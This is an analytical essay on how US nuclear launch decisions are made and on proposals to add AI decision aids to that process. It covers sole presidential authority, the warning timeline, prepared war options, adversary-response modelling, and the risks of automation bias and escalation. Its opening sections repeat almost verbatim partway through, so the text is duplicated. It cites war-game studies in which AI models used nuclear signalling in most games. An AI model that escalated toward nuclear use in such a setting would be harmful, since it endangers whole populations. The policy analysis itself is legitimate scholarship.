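# Structured decision support in nuclear crises and human authority over nuclear use

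## How a decision to use nuclear weapons is made

Structured decision support is any aid, on paper or on a computer, that organises evidence, options, consequences or the order of deliberation for a person who has to decide. A US president who heard that missiles were on their way would have minutes to use several such aids: computerised warning displays, checklists, a scripted telephone conference, and war plans that military staff wrote long before. AI may soon be added to them. General Anthony Cotton, while he commanded US nuclear forces, said that his command would use it "to enable and accelerate human decision-making", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). Specialists disagree about whether decision aids make leaders weigh their options more carefully, and about what it takes for the decision to remain a human one. Both questions depend on the details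 of procedure, and the American procedure is the best documented.

A state's nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, consists of the people, procedures, sensors and networks it uses to detect an attack, decide whether to use nuclear weapons and transmit orders. By some estimates, the American NC3 includes 250 systems on the ground, in the air and in space.

### Who holds final authority

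In the United States the president holds final authority, meaning the exclusive right to order, refuse or stop the use of nuclear weapons. The president can ask for advice but needs nobody's agreement, and according to the Congressional Research Service neither Congress nor the military can overrule the order. The rule dates from September 1948, when the National Security Council adopted a paper that left the decision to the chief executive "when he considers such decision to be required" (Knight-Boyle, *All the King's Weapons*, 2025). The Department of Defense reaffirmed the rule in 2024, but the argument for it has changed. President Truman took control to prevent unnecessary use, telling his defence secretary that he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" choosing the moment. The usual argument today, on Knight-Boyle's reading, is that sole authority lets the country launch quickly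 when it must.

The right to order a nuclear strike is separate from the ability to carry it out. *The Finger on the Button* (Lewis and Tertrais, 2019) notes that most nuclear states, if not all, place legal authority far above the crews who can physically fire the weapons, and that a two-person rule commonly divides the physical act. An American president carries a code that proves identity, while military command centres hold the codes that unlock the weapons. This separation guards against an unauthorised launch but does little to prevent a bad order from the one person entitled to give it. Officers have a duty to obey only lawful orders, according to Brookings' *Reference Sheet on Nuclear Command and Control*, but the Congressional Research Service expects legal doubts to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to a refusal.

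Sources disagree about the defence secretary's role. According to the Brookings account, the secretary or another official would generally verify that the order came from the president. In his 2018 article *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, the Princeton researcher Bruce Blair maintained that the secretary confirms nothing and gives advice only if the president asks for it. Lewis and Tertrais found the same disagreement among current and former officials. The secretary has no veto in any of these accounts.

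Other nuclear states involve more people, at least on paper. *Whose Finger Is on the Button?* (2017), a survey by the Union of Concerned Scientists, describes France as closest to the American model. The French president alone can order a launch, though two senior military officers may take part. In Britain the prime minister gives the order, but defence officials who judge it wrongful can appeal to the monarch. In Russia the president, the defence minister and the chief of the general staff all have access to the codes, and outsiders do not know whether all three must act. India and Pakistan have set up councils, and Pakistan's must reach consensus. In China the authority seems to lie with the Central Military Commission, a body of senior generals and party officials, or perhaps with its chair alone. Experts believe that Israel keeps its weapons under tight civilian control and that no single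 person controls them. The survey omits North Korea, and its accounts of China and Israel rest on very little public evidence.

### From a suspected launch to an order

Suppose missiles are launched from Russian territory. Infrared satellites detect the launch, and ground radars then provide more data and confirmation, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 3-72* (2020), the US military's doctrine for nuclear operations. Early warning is the detection and assessment of a possible missile attack by satellites, radars and their operators. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3* divides this work into four steps. Sensors collect data (surveillance). Staff combine the data with intelligence (correlation). They then check whether the warning is valid, using automated displays and voice calls to the sensor sites (warning). Finally, the commander of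 North American Aerospace Defense Command, a joint US and Canadian headquarters, judges how likely it is that an attack is in progress (assessment).

The warning system uses two types of sensor that work by different physical principles, typically infrared and radar, so that a fault in one type should not be enough to create a convincing false alarm. This comes close to independent confirmation, meaning a check by a source that shares no sensors, data or software with the first, but falls short because both data streams pass through the same integrated warning system before reaching senior leaders.

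The president, the defence secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and other military leaders are then supposed to join an emergency conference by secure line. Blair reports that in exercises and in real incidents, some of them involving North Korea, the call often failed to reach key advisers in time. On some occasions no adviser checked in, which left the president alone with the head of Strategic Command, the headquarters in charge of US nuclear forces. That officer briefs the president on the options and their consequences. Under Department of Defense policy, the briefing should cover the chances of achieving national or military objectives and the diplomatic, strategic, operational and legal implications. Blair says the briefing lasts thirty seconds in some high-threat situations, which is too short to explain all of this.

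The president then chooses. Staff in a Pentagon war room, who have been listening and have begun to prepare the order, ask the president to read out a code from a card that officials call the "biscuit". If the code matches, they send a message shorter than a tweet. It contains the war plan, the starting time, an unlock code, and an authentication code that the launch crews compare with one in their safe. In the U.S. Air Force's *Annex 3-72 Nuclear Operations*, the order passes through the chairman of the Joint Chiefs and the regional and functional commanders on its way to the forces. But Blair describes a message that goes straight to the crews and reaches senior commanders at the same moment, so a commander who wanted to stop the launch would almost certainly be too late.

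| Step | Missile from Russian territory | Missile from a submarine near the US coast | Status of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight to the United States | about 30 minutes | about 15 minutes | Approximate; Congressional Research Service and Blair |
| Detection and first reports | no figure | no figure | |
| Preliminary assessment | within 3 minutes of the first reports | same | A standard for warning crews, as Blair reports it |
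| Assembling the conference | no figure | no figure | |
| Briefing | as little as 30 seconds | same | Blair's estimate for some high-threat cases |
| President's deliberation and choice | 6 minutes or less; under 10 minutes | same | Estimates by Blair and by analysts whom the Congressional Research Service cites; neither separates the two cases |
| Authentication | a few seconds | same | Blair's estimate |
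| Writing and sending the order | about 2 minutes | same | Blair's estimate |
| Launch by silo crews | a little over 1 minute | same | Blair's estimate |

Blair estimates that the silo-based missiles would launch less than five minutes after the president's order. Subtracting those five minutes and the three for assessment from the flight time leaves about 22 minutes for a missile from Russia and about 7 for one from a submarine. The satellites' first report, locating the president and the advisers, and the briefing must also fit within that time. Six minutes of deliberation would therefore barely fit in the submarine case, if at all. The Russian case allows more time on paper, but the estimate of under ten minutes implies that the other steps would use most of it.

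Most of these figures come from Blair, an advocate who co-founded Global Zero, a movement to eliminate nuclear weapons, and wanted the United States to give up rapid launch. The government keeps the details of the system secret. Still, the Congressional Research Service's separate figure is of the same order, and I see no argument in either work that the president would have an unhurried half hour.

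## How a decision to use nuclear weapons is made

Structured decision support is any aid, on paper or on a computer, that organises evidence, options, consequences or the order of deliberation for a person who has to decide. A US president who heard that missiles were on their way would depend on several such aids: computerised warning displays, checklists, a scripted telephone conference, and war plans that military staff wrote in advance. The president would have minutes to use them. AI may soon join these aids. General Anthony Cotton, while he commanded US nuclear forces, said that his command would use it "to enable and accelerate human decision-making", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). Specialists disagree about whether decision aids make leaders weigh their options more carefully, and about what keeps the decision a human one. Both disagreements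 depend on details of procedure, and the American procedure is the best documented.

A state's nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, consists of the people, procedures, sensors and networks it uses to detect an attack, decide on nuclear use and transmit orders. By some estimates, the American NC3 includes 250 systems on the ground, in the air and in space.

### Who holds final authority

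In the United States the president has final authority, meaning the exclusive right to order, refuse or stop the use of nuclear weapons. The president can ask for advice but needs nobody's agreement, and according to the Congressional Research Service neither Congress nor the military can overrule the order. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) traces the rule to September 1948, when the National Security Council adopted a paper that left the decision to the chief executive "when he considers such decision to be required". The Department of Defense reaffirmed the rule in 2024, but the argument for it has changed. President Truman took control to prevent unnecessary use, telling his defence secretary that he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" deciding when to use the weapons. In Knight-Boyle's reading, the usual argument today is that sole authority lets the country launch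 quickly when it must.

The right to give the order is separate from the ability to carry it out. Lewis and Tertrais (2019), in *The Finger on the Button*, point out that most nuclear states, if not all, place legal authority far above the crews who can physically fire the weapons, and that a two-person rule commonly divides the physical act. An American president carries a code to prove their identity, while military command centres hold the codes that unlock the weapons. These arrangements guard against an unauthorised launch but do little to stop a bad order from the one person entitled to give it. Officers have a duty to obey only lawful orders, according to Brookings' *Reference Sheet on Nuclear Command and Control*, but the Congressional Research Service expects legal doubts to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to a refusal.

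Accounts differ on the defence secretary's role. According to Brookings, the secretary or another official would generally verify that the order came from the president. In his 2018 article *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, the Princeton researcher Bruce Blair maintained that the secretary confirms nothing and gives advice only if the president asks. Lewis and Tertrais found the same disagreement among current and former officials. None of these accounts gives the secretary a veto.

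Most other nuclear states involve more people, at least on paper. Of the states surveyed in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Whose Finger Is on the Button?* (2017), France comes closest to the American model. Its president alone can order a launch, though two senior military officers may take part. A British prime minister gives the order, but defence officials who judge it wrongful can appeal to the monarch. In Russia the president, the defence minister and the chief of the general staff all have access to the codes, and outsiders do not know whether all three must act. India and Pakistan have set up councils, and Pakistan's must reach consensus. In China the authority seems to lie with the Central Military Commission, a body of senior generals and party officials, or perhaps with its chair alone. Several experts believe that Israel's weapons are under tight civilian control and that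 no single person controls them. The survey omits North Korea, and its accounts of China and Israel rest on very little public evidence.

### From a suspected launch to an order

If missiles were launched from Russian territory, infrared satellites would detect the launch and ground radars would then confirm it and supply further data, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 3-72* (2020), the US military's doctrine for nuclear operations. Detecting and assessing a possible missile attack in this way is called early warning. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3* divides the work into four steps. Sensors collect data (surveillance). Staff combine the data with intelligence (correlation). They check whether the warning is valid, using automated displays and voice calls to the sensor sites (warning). The commander of North American Aerospace Defense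 Command, a joint US and Canadian headquarters, judges how likely it is that an attack is in progress (assessment).

The warning system uses two types of sensor that work by different physical principles, typically infrared and radar, so that a fault in one type should not by itself produce a convincing false warning. This is close to independent confirmation, which means checking a warning against a source that shares no sensors, data or software with the first. It falls somewhat short because data from both types pass through the same integrated warning system before reaching senior leaders.

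The president, the defence secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and other military leaders should then join an emergency conference by secure line. Blair reports that in exercises and in real incidents, some of them involving North Korea, the call often failed to reach key advisers in time. Sometimes no adviser checked in, which left the president alone with the head of Strategic Command, the headquarters in charge of US nuclear forces. That officer briefs the president on the options. Under Department of Defense policy, the briefing covers the chances of achieving national or military objectives and the diplomatic, strategic, operational and legal implications. Blair reports that in some high-threat situations the briefing lasts thirty seconds, which is too short to explain all of this.

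The president then chooses. Staff in a Pentagon war room, who have been listening and have begun to prepare the order, ask the president for a code from a card that officials call the "biscuit". If the code matches, they send a message shorter than a tweet. It contains the war plan, the starting time, an unlock code and an authentication code, which the launch crews compare with one in their safe. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Annex 3-72 Nuclear Operations*, the order passes through the chairman of the Joint Chiefs and the combatant commanders before it reaches the forces. But Blair describes a message that goes straight to the crews and reaches senior commanders at the same time, so a commander who tried to stop the launch would almost certainly be too late.

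| Step | Missile from Russian territory | Missile from a submarine near the US coast | Status of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight to the United States | about 30 minutes | about 15 minutes | Approximate; Congressional Research Service and Blair |
| Detection and first reports | no figure | no figure | |
| Preliminary assessment | within 3 minutes of the first reports | same | A standard for warning crews, as Blair reports it |
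| Assembling the conference | no figure | no figure | |
| Briefing | as little as 30 seconds | same | Blair's estimate for some high-threat cases |
| President's deliberation and choice | 6 minutes or less (Blair); under 10 minutes (other analysts) | same | Estimates; the second comes from the Congressional Research Service, and neither separates the two cases |
| Authentication | a few seconds | same | Blair's estimate |
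| Writing and sending the order | about 2 minutes | same | Blair's estimate |
| Launch by silo crews | a little over 1 minute | same | Blair's estimate |

Blair estimates that the silo-based missiles would launch less than five minutes after the president's order. Subtracting those five minutes and the three for assessment from the flight time leaves about 22 minutes for a missile from Russia and about 7 for one from a submarine. The satellites' first report, the search for the president and the advisers, and the briefing must also fit into that time, so six minutes of deliberation would barely fit in the submarine case, if at all. The Russian case leaves more time, but the estimate of under ten minutes implies that the other steps would use up most of it.

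Most of these figures come from Blair, an advocate who co-founded Global Zero, a movement to eliminate nuclear weapons, and wanted the United States to give up rapid launch. The government keeps the details of the system secret, but the separate estimate from the Congressional Research Service is of the same order.

The deadline applies only if the president wants to launch on warning, which means ordering retaliation after sensors detect an attack but before the warheads arrive. The Congressional Research Service calls this "launch under attack". The argument for it is that silos and command posts are vulnerable, so a president who waits may have fewer weapons left and less ability to direct them. Submarines weaken that argument because they can hide at sea and wait months to fire.

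The president is formally free to wait, but Blair objects that the procedure discourages it. Checklists drive the reaction at every level, and everyone expects the president to authorise a response, a pressure known as "jamming". According to the Congressional Research Service's summary, defenders of prompt launch reply that a president can always delay and would be unlikely to mistake an ambiguous signal for an all-out attack, and that being able to either launch promptly or wait strengthens deterrence. Their critics point to the false alarms of the Cold War. Time pressure matters much less outside this scenario. The Union of Concerned Scientists regard the immediate decision as the exception, and a president considering first use of nuclear weapons might deliberate for days.

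### The prepared options

A military aide who stays near the president carries the "football", a satchel containing the war plans and, according to Blair, a single page that shows the major options graphically. The president can choose one of these options or, if time permits, ask Strategic Command to prepare another. An existing option takes minutes to execute, while a new one would take hours to days by Blair's estimate.

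Military staff prepare the president's options in advance. Planners start from presidential guidance, nominate and vet targets, model how each structure would respond to a nuclear explosion, match weapons to targets, and then coordinate the timing and routes. Strategic Command does this down to the individual sortie, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Planning Considerations* (2020). No president could do any of this work in six minutes, so the president chooses from a menu of a few courses of action that the forces can carry out.

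Preparing the options in advance also limits what the president can choose. If planners left an option out, the president cannot use it within the deadline, and a president who dislikes every option on the menu can only take one of them or wait. Presidents help shape the menu by issuing the guidance that planners start from, but a president who approves guidance in peacetime may not foresee the crisis in which it will matter. Nongovernmental analysts cited by the Congressional Research Service believe that recent reviews have added options, some of which may be more limited or non-nuclear. These additions would give the president more choice, but still only among options prepared in advance.

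The first use of the atomic bomb shows how much an existing plan can shape a decision. In April 1945 Truman read a memorandum by General Leslie Groves, the director of the Manhattan Project, which assumed that the United States would use the bomb against Japan. Truman later insisted that the final decision had been his, but Groves, whom Knight-Boyle quotes, called it "a decision not to upset the existing plans".

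### Where decision aids come in

American doctrine divides nuclear command and control into five functions, which *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025) defines. Force management means assigning, training, deploying, maintaining and supplying the forces. Planning means developing and modifying plans for using the weapons. Situation monitoring means collecting, assessing and distributing information about forces, possible targets and events around the world, including warnings of an attack. Decision-making covers the assessment, review and consultation that precede an order. Force direction means carrying out the order, whether it is to execute a strike, to terminate one, or to destroy or disable weapons.

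Aids for the person at the top belong mainly to situation monitoring, planning and decision-making, and they can support a decision in four ways.

An aid can combine information, as the warning system does when it merges satellite, radar and intelligence data into one assessment. A fault in this step can make a nonexistent attack look real. Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, saw no evidence in 2025 that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems or formal decision procedures. He expected AI to enter indirectly, through related intelligence and surveillance systems, so leaders might not know it had shaped the information they received.

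A decision aid can generate options, as war planners do. Faults at this stage are harder to notice, because the president never sees an option that was left out.

Estimating consequences is the most mathematical of the four. The Department of Defense's measure of success against a target is damage expectancy, which is the product of two probabilities:

damage expectancy = probability of arrival × probability of damage

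The probability of arrival is the product of the weapon system's reliability, its chance of surviving an enemy strike before launch, and its chance of getting through the defences. In an invented example, a weapon with 0.9 for reliability, 0.9 for survival and 1.0 for penetration has a probability of arrival of 0.81. If a weapon that arrives has a 0.9 chance of destroying the target, damage expectancy is about 0.73. Planners estimate harm to civilians and friendly forces in a separate analysis. The formula leaves out how the enemy would respond, which is probably the consequence a president would most need to know.

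Finally, an aid can structure the deliberation by setting who speaks, in what order and for how long. The conference script and the checklists already do this. Blair objects that they hurry the president towards retaliation, but a checklist could instead require participants to hear the case for waiting before the options for striking.

### In, on and out of the loop

Debates about automation use three terms for a person's role. With a human in the loop, the system cannot act until a person authorises it. American launch crews work this way, since they need a valid order before they fire. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself unless a person stops it, as when a warship's defensive gun automatically engages incoming missiles while an operator watches. With a human out of the loop, the system acts and nobody can intervene. An example would be a fully automatic "dead hand" that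 launched missiles once its sensors detected nuclear explosions, without a new decision by national leaders or any way to cancel the launch.

Being on the loop is much less useful with nuclear missiles than with a ship's gun. *Three Heads Are Better Than One* (Union of Concerned Scientists, 2020) emphasises that nobody can recall a launched ballistic missile or order it to self-destruct. The person would therefore have to intervene before lift-off, in a sequence that lasts under five minutes.

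The United States has promised to keep a human in the loop. By the definition above, it would keep that promise even in Blair's worst case, in which the president hears a thirty-second briefing from one officer and picks a plan from a single page. Meaningful human control is a stricter standard because it requires that the person have the time, information and practical freedom to question and reject what the system offers.

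## The arguments that decision aids make leaders more careful, or less

Judging whether a decision aid makes a leader more careful requires defining "careful" in terms of acts that an outsider could check from the record of a meeting. Four acts meet that test: the leader considers several options, including waiting and talking to the adversary; someone estimates the consequences of each option; someone looks for evidence against the favoured view; and the leader reconsiders the choice before the order goes out.

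These acts are close to the reverse of a list by the psychologist Irving Janis, who studied how capable groups make disastrous decisions. *Groupthink theory*, a summary of his work, lists signs of a defective decision that include incomplete surveys of alternatives and objectives, failures to examine risks and to reappraise rejected alternatives, and a poor search for information. Psychologists call careful decision-making "vigilant", a term they associate with Janis and Mann's *Decision making* (1977).

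Vigilance does not guarantee that a leader chooses well, since luck also matters. It also takes time, and some researchers doubt that it is as valuable as its reputation suggests. For *Tell It Like It Is*, Kelman, Sanders and colleagues interviewed heads of US federal agencies and found that the outstanding ones valued decisiveness more than the others did. They suggested that "paralysis by analysis" may endanger government at least as much as groupthink. That finding applies poorly to nuclear weapons, because a president cannot undo a missile launch, whereas agency heads can usually correct a decision they made too fast.

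The political scientist Alexander George wanted the people around a leader to do much of the work of staying vigilant. In *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy*, George (1972) proposed an organised debate among advisers and gave the leader three tasks: to make sure that advocates cover the range of interesting options, to compensate for differences in the resources they need to argue well, and to correct faults in the process before they harm the choice. Advocates would come from different parts of the organisation, or from outside it if necessary, and central management would keep the debate balanced.

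The emergency conference on a missile warning, in which the head of Strategic Command may be the only adviser, falls well short of what George's method requires. Nobody has prepared the case for waiting in as much detail as the strike options. A decision aid could reduce that imbalance by presenting "wait for confirmation" and "call Moscow" in the same format as the strikes, with the consequences of each, but it could make the imbalance worse if only Strategic Command had the software. Either way, debate among advisers takes hours or days, so George's method suits slower crises and the peacetime work of drafting options better than a six-minute decision.

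Debate among advisers can go wrong even when there is time for it. *Harnessing Conflict in Foreign Policy Making*, a review of three decades of later research, describes presidents as caught between excessive conformity and destructive conflict among their advisers. It finds that a devil's advocate, an adviser assigned to oppose the prevailing view, helps somewhat against conformity but is hard to use well. A language model, an AI system trained on large amounts of text to produce text, could generate the objections without anyone risking a career, but a leader could ignore them just as easily.

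### Stress, structure and a machine without fear

Supporters of AI aids argue that stress narrows a leader's attention, and that a structured aid brings back the options and evidence the leader has overlooked. They also argue that a machine adds a perspective free of fear, so leaders who have both the aid and this perspective will choose better. Each step has evidence or good sense behind it, but there are serious objections to each.

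The claim about stress comes from the same psychological theory as the idea of vigilance. *Beyond Fiasco* summarises Janis and Mann's view that vital, emotionally charged issues produce "hot" thinking, which leads people to make errors when they scan the alternatives. Under this stress people fall into defensive avoidance, in which they stop searching properly, distort the meaning of warnings, forget selectively and rationalise. The theory also predicts that people are more vigilant under moderate stress than under very low or very high stress.

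Tait (1986), in *Strategic Organizational Decisions and Stress*, tested that prediction with questionnaires from executives at 263 medium-sized manufacturing companies that had opened or expanded plants, or planned to. She found very limited support. Of four measures of vigilance, only the number of alternatives considered showed the predicted curve, and only weakly (p < .08, short of the usual .05). Two other measures rose steadily with stress. Executives planning a factory are a poor proxy for a president who has just heard of incoming missiles, so the study doesn't show what extreme stress does. It does suggest that some stress accompanies more care, in which case an aid that only reassured people could do harm.

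Fatigue is a simpler problem for decision aids to address, because detecting it requires no model of the adversary. A wearable device that tracked sleep and heart rate could warn a commander that exhaustion was likely to impair judgement. The obvious objection is privacy, since foreign intelligence services would also want data on a head of state's fatigue.

Structure is where AI proposals become more ambitious. Peters (2026), in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, wants American war planners to use AI to estimate how an adversary would react to each course of action. Peters works at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington. His model would combine Chinese decision-making, profiles of individual leaders, assumed objectives, the forces on each side and how much each side has at stake. He invents an example in which the United States destroys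 a naval base on the Chinese island of Hainan with conventional weapons:

| Chinese response in Peters's example | Chance |
|---|---|
| Large conventional attacks on US bases in Guam and Japan | 68% |
| No response | 20% |
| Nuclear strike on the US base in Guam | 10% |
| Nuclear strike on Hawaii | 2% |

The proposal would add an estimate of the enemy's response, which damage expectancy leaves out. An estimate of a 12% chance of nuclear retaliation might well make a planner stop and look for another option. Commanders would treat the estimate as one input, and people would still choose the targets and actions.

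It is unclear where the 12% would come from. Weather forecasters can check their 10% forecasts against thousands of days, but Peters's 10% for a strike on Guam has no such record behind it. Showing that his figure was too high, at the usual 5% threshold, would take 29 comparable attacks in a row without such a strike, and no such series exists. Even 28 would not be enough, because a true 10% risk would produce a run that long about 5.2% of the time (0.9 to the 28th power). Peters concludes that if AI can predict an adversary's reactions better than people can, it is irresponsible not to use it. His argument depends almost entirely on that condition, and his article offers no evidence that AI meets it.

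RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* describes a research project with a more modest aim: it explores possible outcomes and is explicitly not meant to predict them. The project gives a language model military doctrine, historical cases, lessons from wargames and a procedure that requires it to weigh escalation explicitly against restraint. The model then works through scenarios, such as a US–China conflict over Taiwan in 2030, hundreds of times under varying conditions. Planners could use the results to find options they had overlooked, which would support careful evaluation without requiring anyone to trust a predicted probability.

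Exploration is hard to keep separate from prediction once the results travel up the chain of command. A staff officer's note that China used nuclear weapons "in 10% of runs" looks very much like a forecast that there is a 10% chance it will. Critics of generative AI in crisis planning use the term "synthetic foresight" for machine-generated pictures of the future that decision-makers may treat as evidence-based forecasts. Their criticism has three parts, each addressing a different step of the favourable argument.

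Vivid scenarios can make escalation thinkable. A planning staff that sees a Chinese nuclear strike in simulation after simulation may begin to plan around it, even if nothing in past Chinese behaviour supports it. When a language model generates the scenarios, its training data may also make escalation more common in them, because historians and strategists write much more about wars and escalating crises than about confrontations that came to nothing. This mechanism is plausible, but its effect on a real nuclear staff is unproven. A vivid picture of a burning city might equally frighten a leader into restraint.

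Simulations so far give the critics some support, but less than a widely repeated figure suggests. Peters reports that AI used nuclear weapons in 95% of the simulated conflicts in a King's College London study. But King's College London's *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure* reports that both sides engaged in nuclear signalling in 95% of games, and that full-scale nuclear war was rare.

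Structure can also reduce the number of options. A 2023 US Army handbook advises commanders that developing fewer courses of action saves planning time, and that when time is extremely short they can have their staff develop only one. An AI system could help by comparing terrain, weather, forces and civilian risks across many possible courses and ranking the best. That would spare a tired staff much work, and commanders would still judge the result themselves. But if nobody entered "wait" or "talk", the ranking would omit those options, as would any other prepared menu.

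### Empathy from a machine

Nicholas Wheeler and Marcus Holmes, two scholars of international relations, have made the fullest case for hoping that a machine could add a calmer perspective. They set it out in a 2024 article, *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Crisis Decision Making*, and summarised it in a policy report by Erskine (2025), *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making*. Their argument starts from the security dilemma, in which steps that one state takes for its own safety make another state feel threatened. Leaders show "security dilemma sensibility" when they accept that an adversary may be acting out of fear and that their own actions may have helped to cause that fear.

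Wheeler and Holmes argue that AI might strengthen this sensibility by finding patterns in historical and current data that human analysts overlook. In thought experiments, they apply the idea to the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 and to Able Archer, a 1983 NATO exercise. Scimex's press summary, *Could AI help us navigate a nuclear missile crisis?*, presents AI as an unemotional adviser that can help people work out an adversary's possible motives, although it cannot experience fear or trust.

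A system without feelings can still list "they are afraid of us" among the explanations for a troop movement, an explanation that an analyst among angry colleagues might leave out. Used this way, a decision aid would help people look for contrary evidence. Thought experiments that imagine using AI in the Cuban Missile Crisis are weak support for this, because anyone running them already knows how the crisis ended and what the other side wanted, and the hard part in October 1962 was finding that out in time.

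The people involved in 1962 also showed restraint without a machine's help. According to Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war*, President Kennedy chose a naval quarantine and quiet diplomacy over strikes that could easily have led to Soviet escalation. Wheeler and Holmes themselves warn that relying too much on AI could depersonalise diplomacy, because trust often comes from meetings between people. *Surviving the Unmanageable* also credits empathy, restraint and clear communication with keeping Cold War crises from turning nuclear, and it argues for building security dilemma sensibility before a crisis begins. On that view, an aid that a leader first consults at the height of a crisis comes too late to bring most of the benefits its supporters hope for.

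The "synthetic foresight" critics reply more directly that decision aids can give leaders false certainty about an adversary's intent. In 2025, after US strikes on its territory, Iran fired missiles at an American base in Qatar and caused no casualties. Human analysts could read the attack as a deliberate signal of restraint. Software that sorted events into hostile and harmless might well have recorded it as hostile, with a high confidence score. The score would be accurate in one sense, since a missile attack is a hostile act, but it would still mislead a president who wanted to know whether Iran intended to go further.

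Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, “war”*, worry that people increasingly mistake the fluent output of language models for the product of reasoned or even ethical deliberation. That mistake would add to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other available evidence contradicts it. Experimenters have measured this bias in other settings. A machine's apparent neutrality makes it attractive as an adviser, but may also make people less inclined to argue with it. Erskine and Miller also maintain that these models cannot deliberate or exercise judgement at all. Many AI researchers would dispute that, but the worry does not depend on it, because a system could reason very well and still have almost no evidence about a foreign leader's intentions.

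Johnson, in *Foxes And Hedgehogs In Human-Machine Nuclear Decision-Making*, expects flexible leaders who think in probabilities to handle the same machine advice very differently from leaders who hold firmly to a doctrine. If that is right, an aid could prompt one president to ask better questions and give another a number to use to end the discussion. Testing the aid with one kind of leader would then provide little evidence of how the other kind would use it.

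Finally, simulations can change the behaviour they are supposed to anticipate. Suppose one state's system puts the chance of an enemy attack at 80%, and the state disperses its bombers as a precaution. The enemy's system registers the dispersal as preparation for a first strike, and the enemy moves its missiles out of their garrisons. The first state's estimate then rises to 90%, apparently confirmed by events that the original estimate caused. Human staffs have always been able to escalate in this way without AI, but AI could make the process faster and attach a precise figure to every stage. This feedback is also the most difficult objection to the conclusion that leaders would choose better, because each leader in the example could be evaluating the available evidence carefully.

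### More time, or a faster race

Supporters of AI also argue that it could give the president more time to decide, because a computer can process sensor data faster than people can. This argument depends much less on inferring an adversary's intentions. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) holds that if AI in early warning and surveillance could extend decision time, it could greatly reduce the risk of inadvertent escalation.

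Two specialists argued over the claim in the *PONI Live Debate* (2025), held in Washington by the Center for Strategic and International Studies. Sarah Mineiro, a space and defence consultant, supported using AI in almost all of nuclear command, control and communications, except to release weapons automatically. She argued that because a missile's flight time is more or less fixed, characterising the launch and flight path faster would "expand the decision space" for the person who has to respond. She meant AI that sorts very large amounts of data, and she explicitly ruled out using generative AI to draft the response.

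Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, called buying time "an admirable goal" but doubted that AI would achieve it. He argued that an algorithm's warning adds uncertainty to an already chaotic situation if leaders do not know whether to trust it, and that they may spend the minutes they have gained arguing about the algorithm. Players in a Carnegie Endowment exercise on Taiwan similarly slowed down to examine an AI's reasoning.

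Scharre's deeper objection was that AI systems do badly in situations outside their training data, and there is fortunately no body of data on nuclear war. A system could therefore perform well for years in peacetime, earn its operators' trust and then fail in the first real crisis. Developers of self-driving cars can test them on the roads where they will operate, and have had accidents along the way, but developers of nuclear command systems cannot learn like that. Scharre also did not accept a human in the loop as sufficient protection, because human operators were nominally in control of the Patriot air-defence system when it shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003.

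Scharre's and Mineiro's positions were closer than the format suggested. Scharre accepted computer vision that identifies a mobile missile launcher, because the task has plenty of examples and a clear right answer. Mineiro thought AI was less appropriate the closer it came to the choice of a counterstrike. She conceded that she had no easy answer to automation bias under time pressure, and that investigators could not always trace who was responsible for a faulty input. They disagreed mainly about how much unreliability the system could tolerate. Mineiro trusted the Pentagon to vet the technology thoroughly. Scharre said that an AI that was right 80% or 90% of the time would be fine in many fields but unacceptable in this one.

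Both of them gave too little attention to how much time the software could save. If it completed the warning crews' three-minute assessment instantly, it would add at most three minutes to the president's six or so, which would be worthwhile. Gaining more time would require warning hours or days before a launch, which means predicting what an adversary is about to do. Scharre called a predictive system for surprise attack "a terrible application, because we don't have the data". The technology therefore seems more dependable for speeding up assessments than for predicting attacks, although prediction could gain more time.

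Others have argued that AI might speed up both sides, a point neither debater made. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* lists increased speed and shortened decision-making among the features of the digital age that could upset stability between nuclear rivals. American University's *New Technology and Nuclear Risk* explains that a state that fears losing quickly has reason to respond quickly, which raises its chances of miscalculating. It also allows that AI could improve leaders' awareness of the situation, so the two effects may well occur together.

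A state can use the time that faster systems save to deliberate longer or to strike sooner. Its rival has little reason to worry if faster warning gives the president longer to consider. But if the state uses faster warning, planning and targeting to strike sooner, the rival has less time and will want to speed up as well. The rival cannot easily tell which use the state intends, because it sees only that the state has bought faster systems.

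In Erskine's report, Benjamin Zala of Monash University proposes avoiding part of this problem by limiting what states use AI-assisted warning data for. He would prioritise tasks such as calculating evasive manoeuvres during an attack and verifying arms control agreements. He also suggests that better anomaly detection could make a state more confident that its retaliatory forces would survive. This kind of aid does not shorten the president's decision time, and it makes waiting less risky.

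### What an alarm proves

A warning gives a president evidence that an attack is under way, and simple probability shows how strong that evidence is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an alarm detects 99% of attacks and sounds falsely in 1 of every 10,000 hours, or about once every fourteen months. Most people who heard it would probably assume that an attack was almost certain.

That depends on how likely an attack was before the alarm sounded, which statisticians call the prior probability, or prior. If the chance of an attack in any given hour were 1 in 1,000,000, there would be 100 attacks over 100 million hours, and the alarm would detect 99 of them. It would also sound falsely about 10,000 times. Only 99 of roughly 10,100 alarms would be real, or about 1%. If the two countries were in a severe crisis and the chance were 1 in 1,000, the same 100 million hours would contain 100,000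 attacks. The alarm would detect 99,000 of them and sound falsely slightly fewer than 10,000 times, so the chance that an alarm was real would be about 91%.

The general rule, known as Bayes' theorem, is easiest to use with odds:

odds of attack after the alarm = odds before the alarm × (0.99 ÷ 0.0001)

The alarm multiplies the odds by 9,900 in both cases. A second alarm of the same quality multiplies them by 9,900 again if it is independent of the first.

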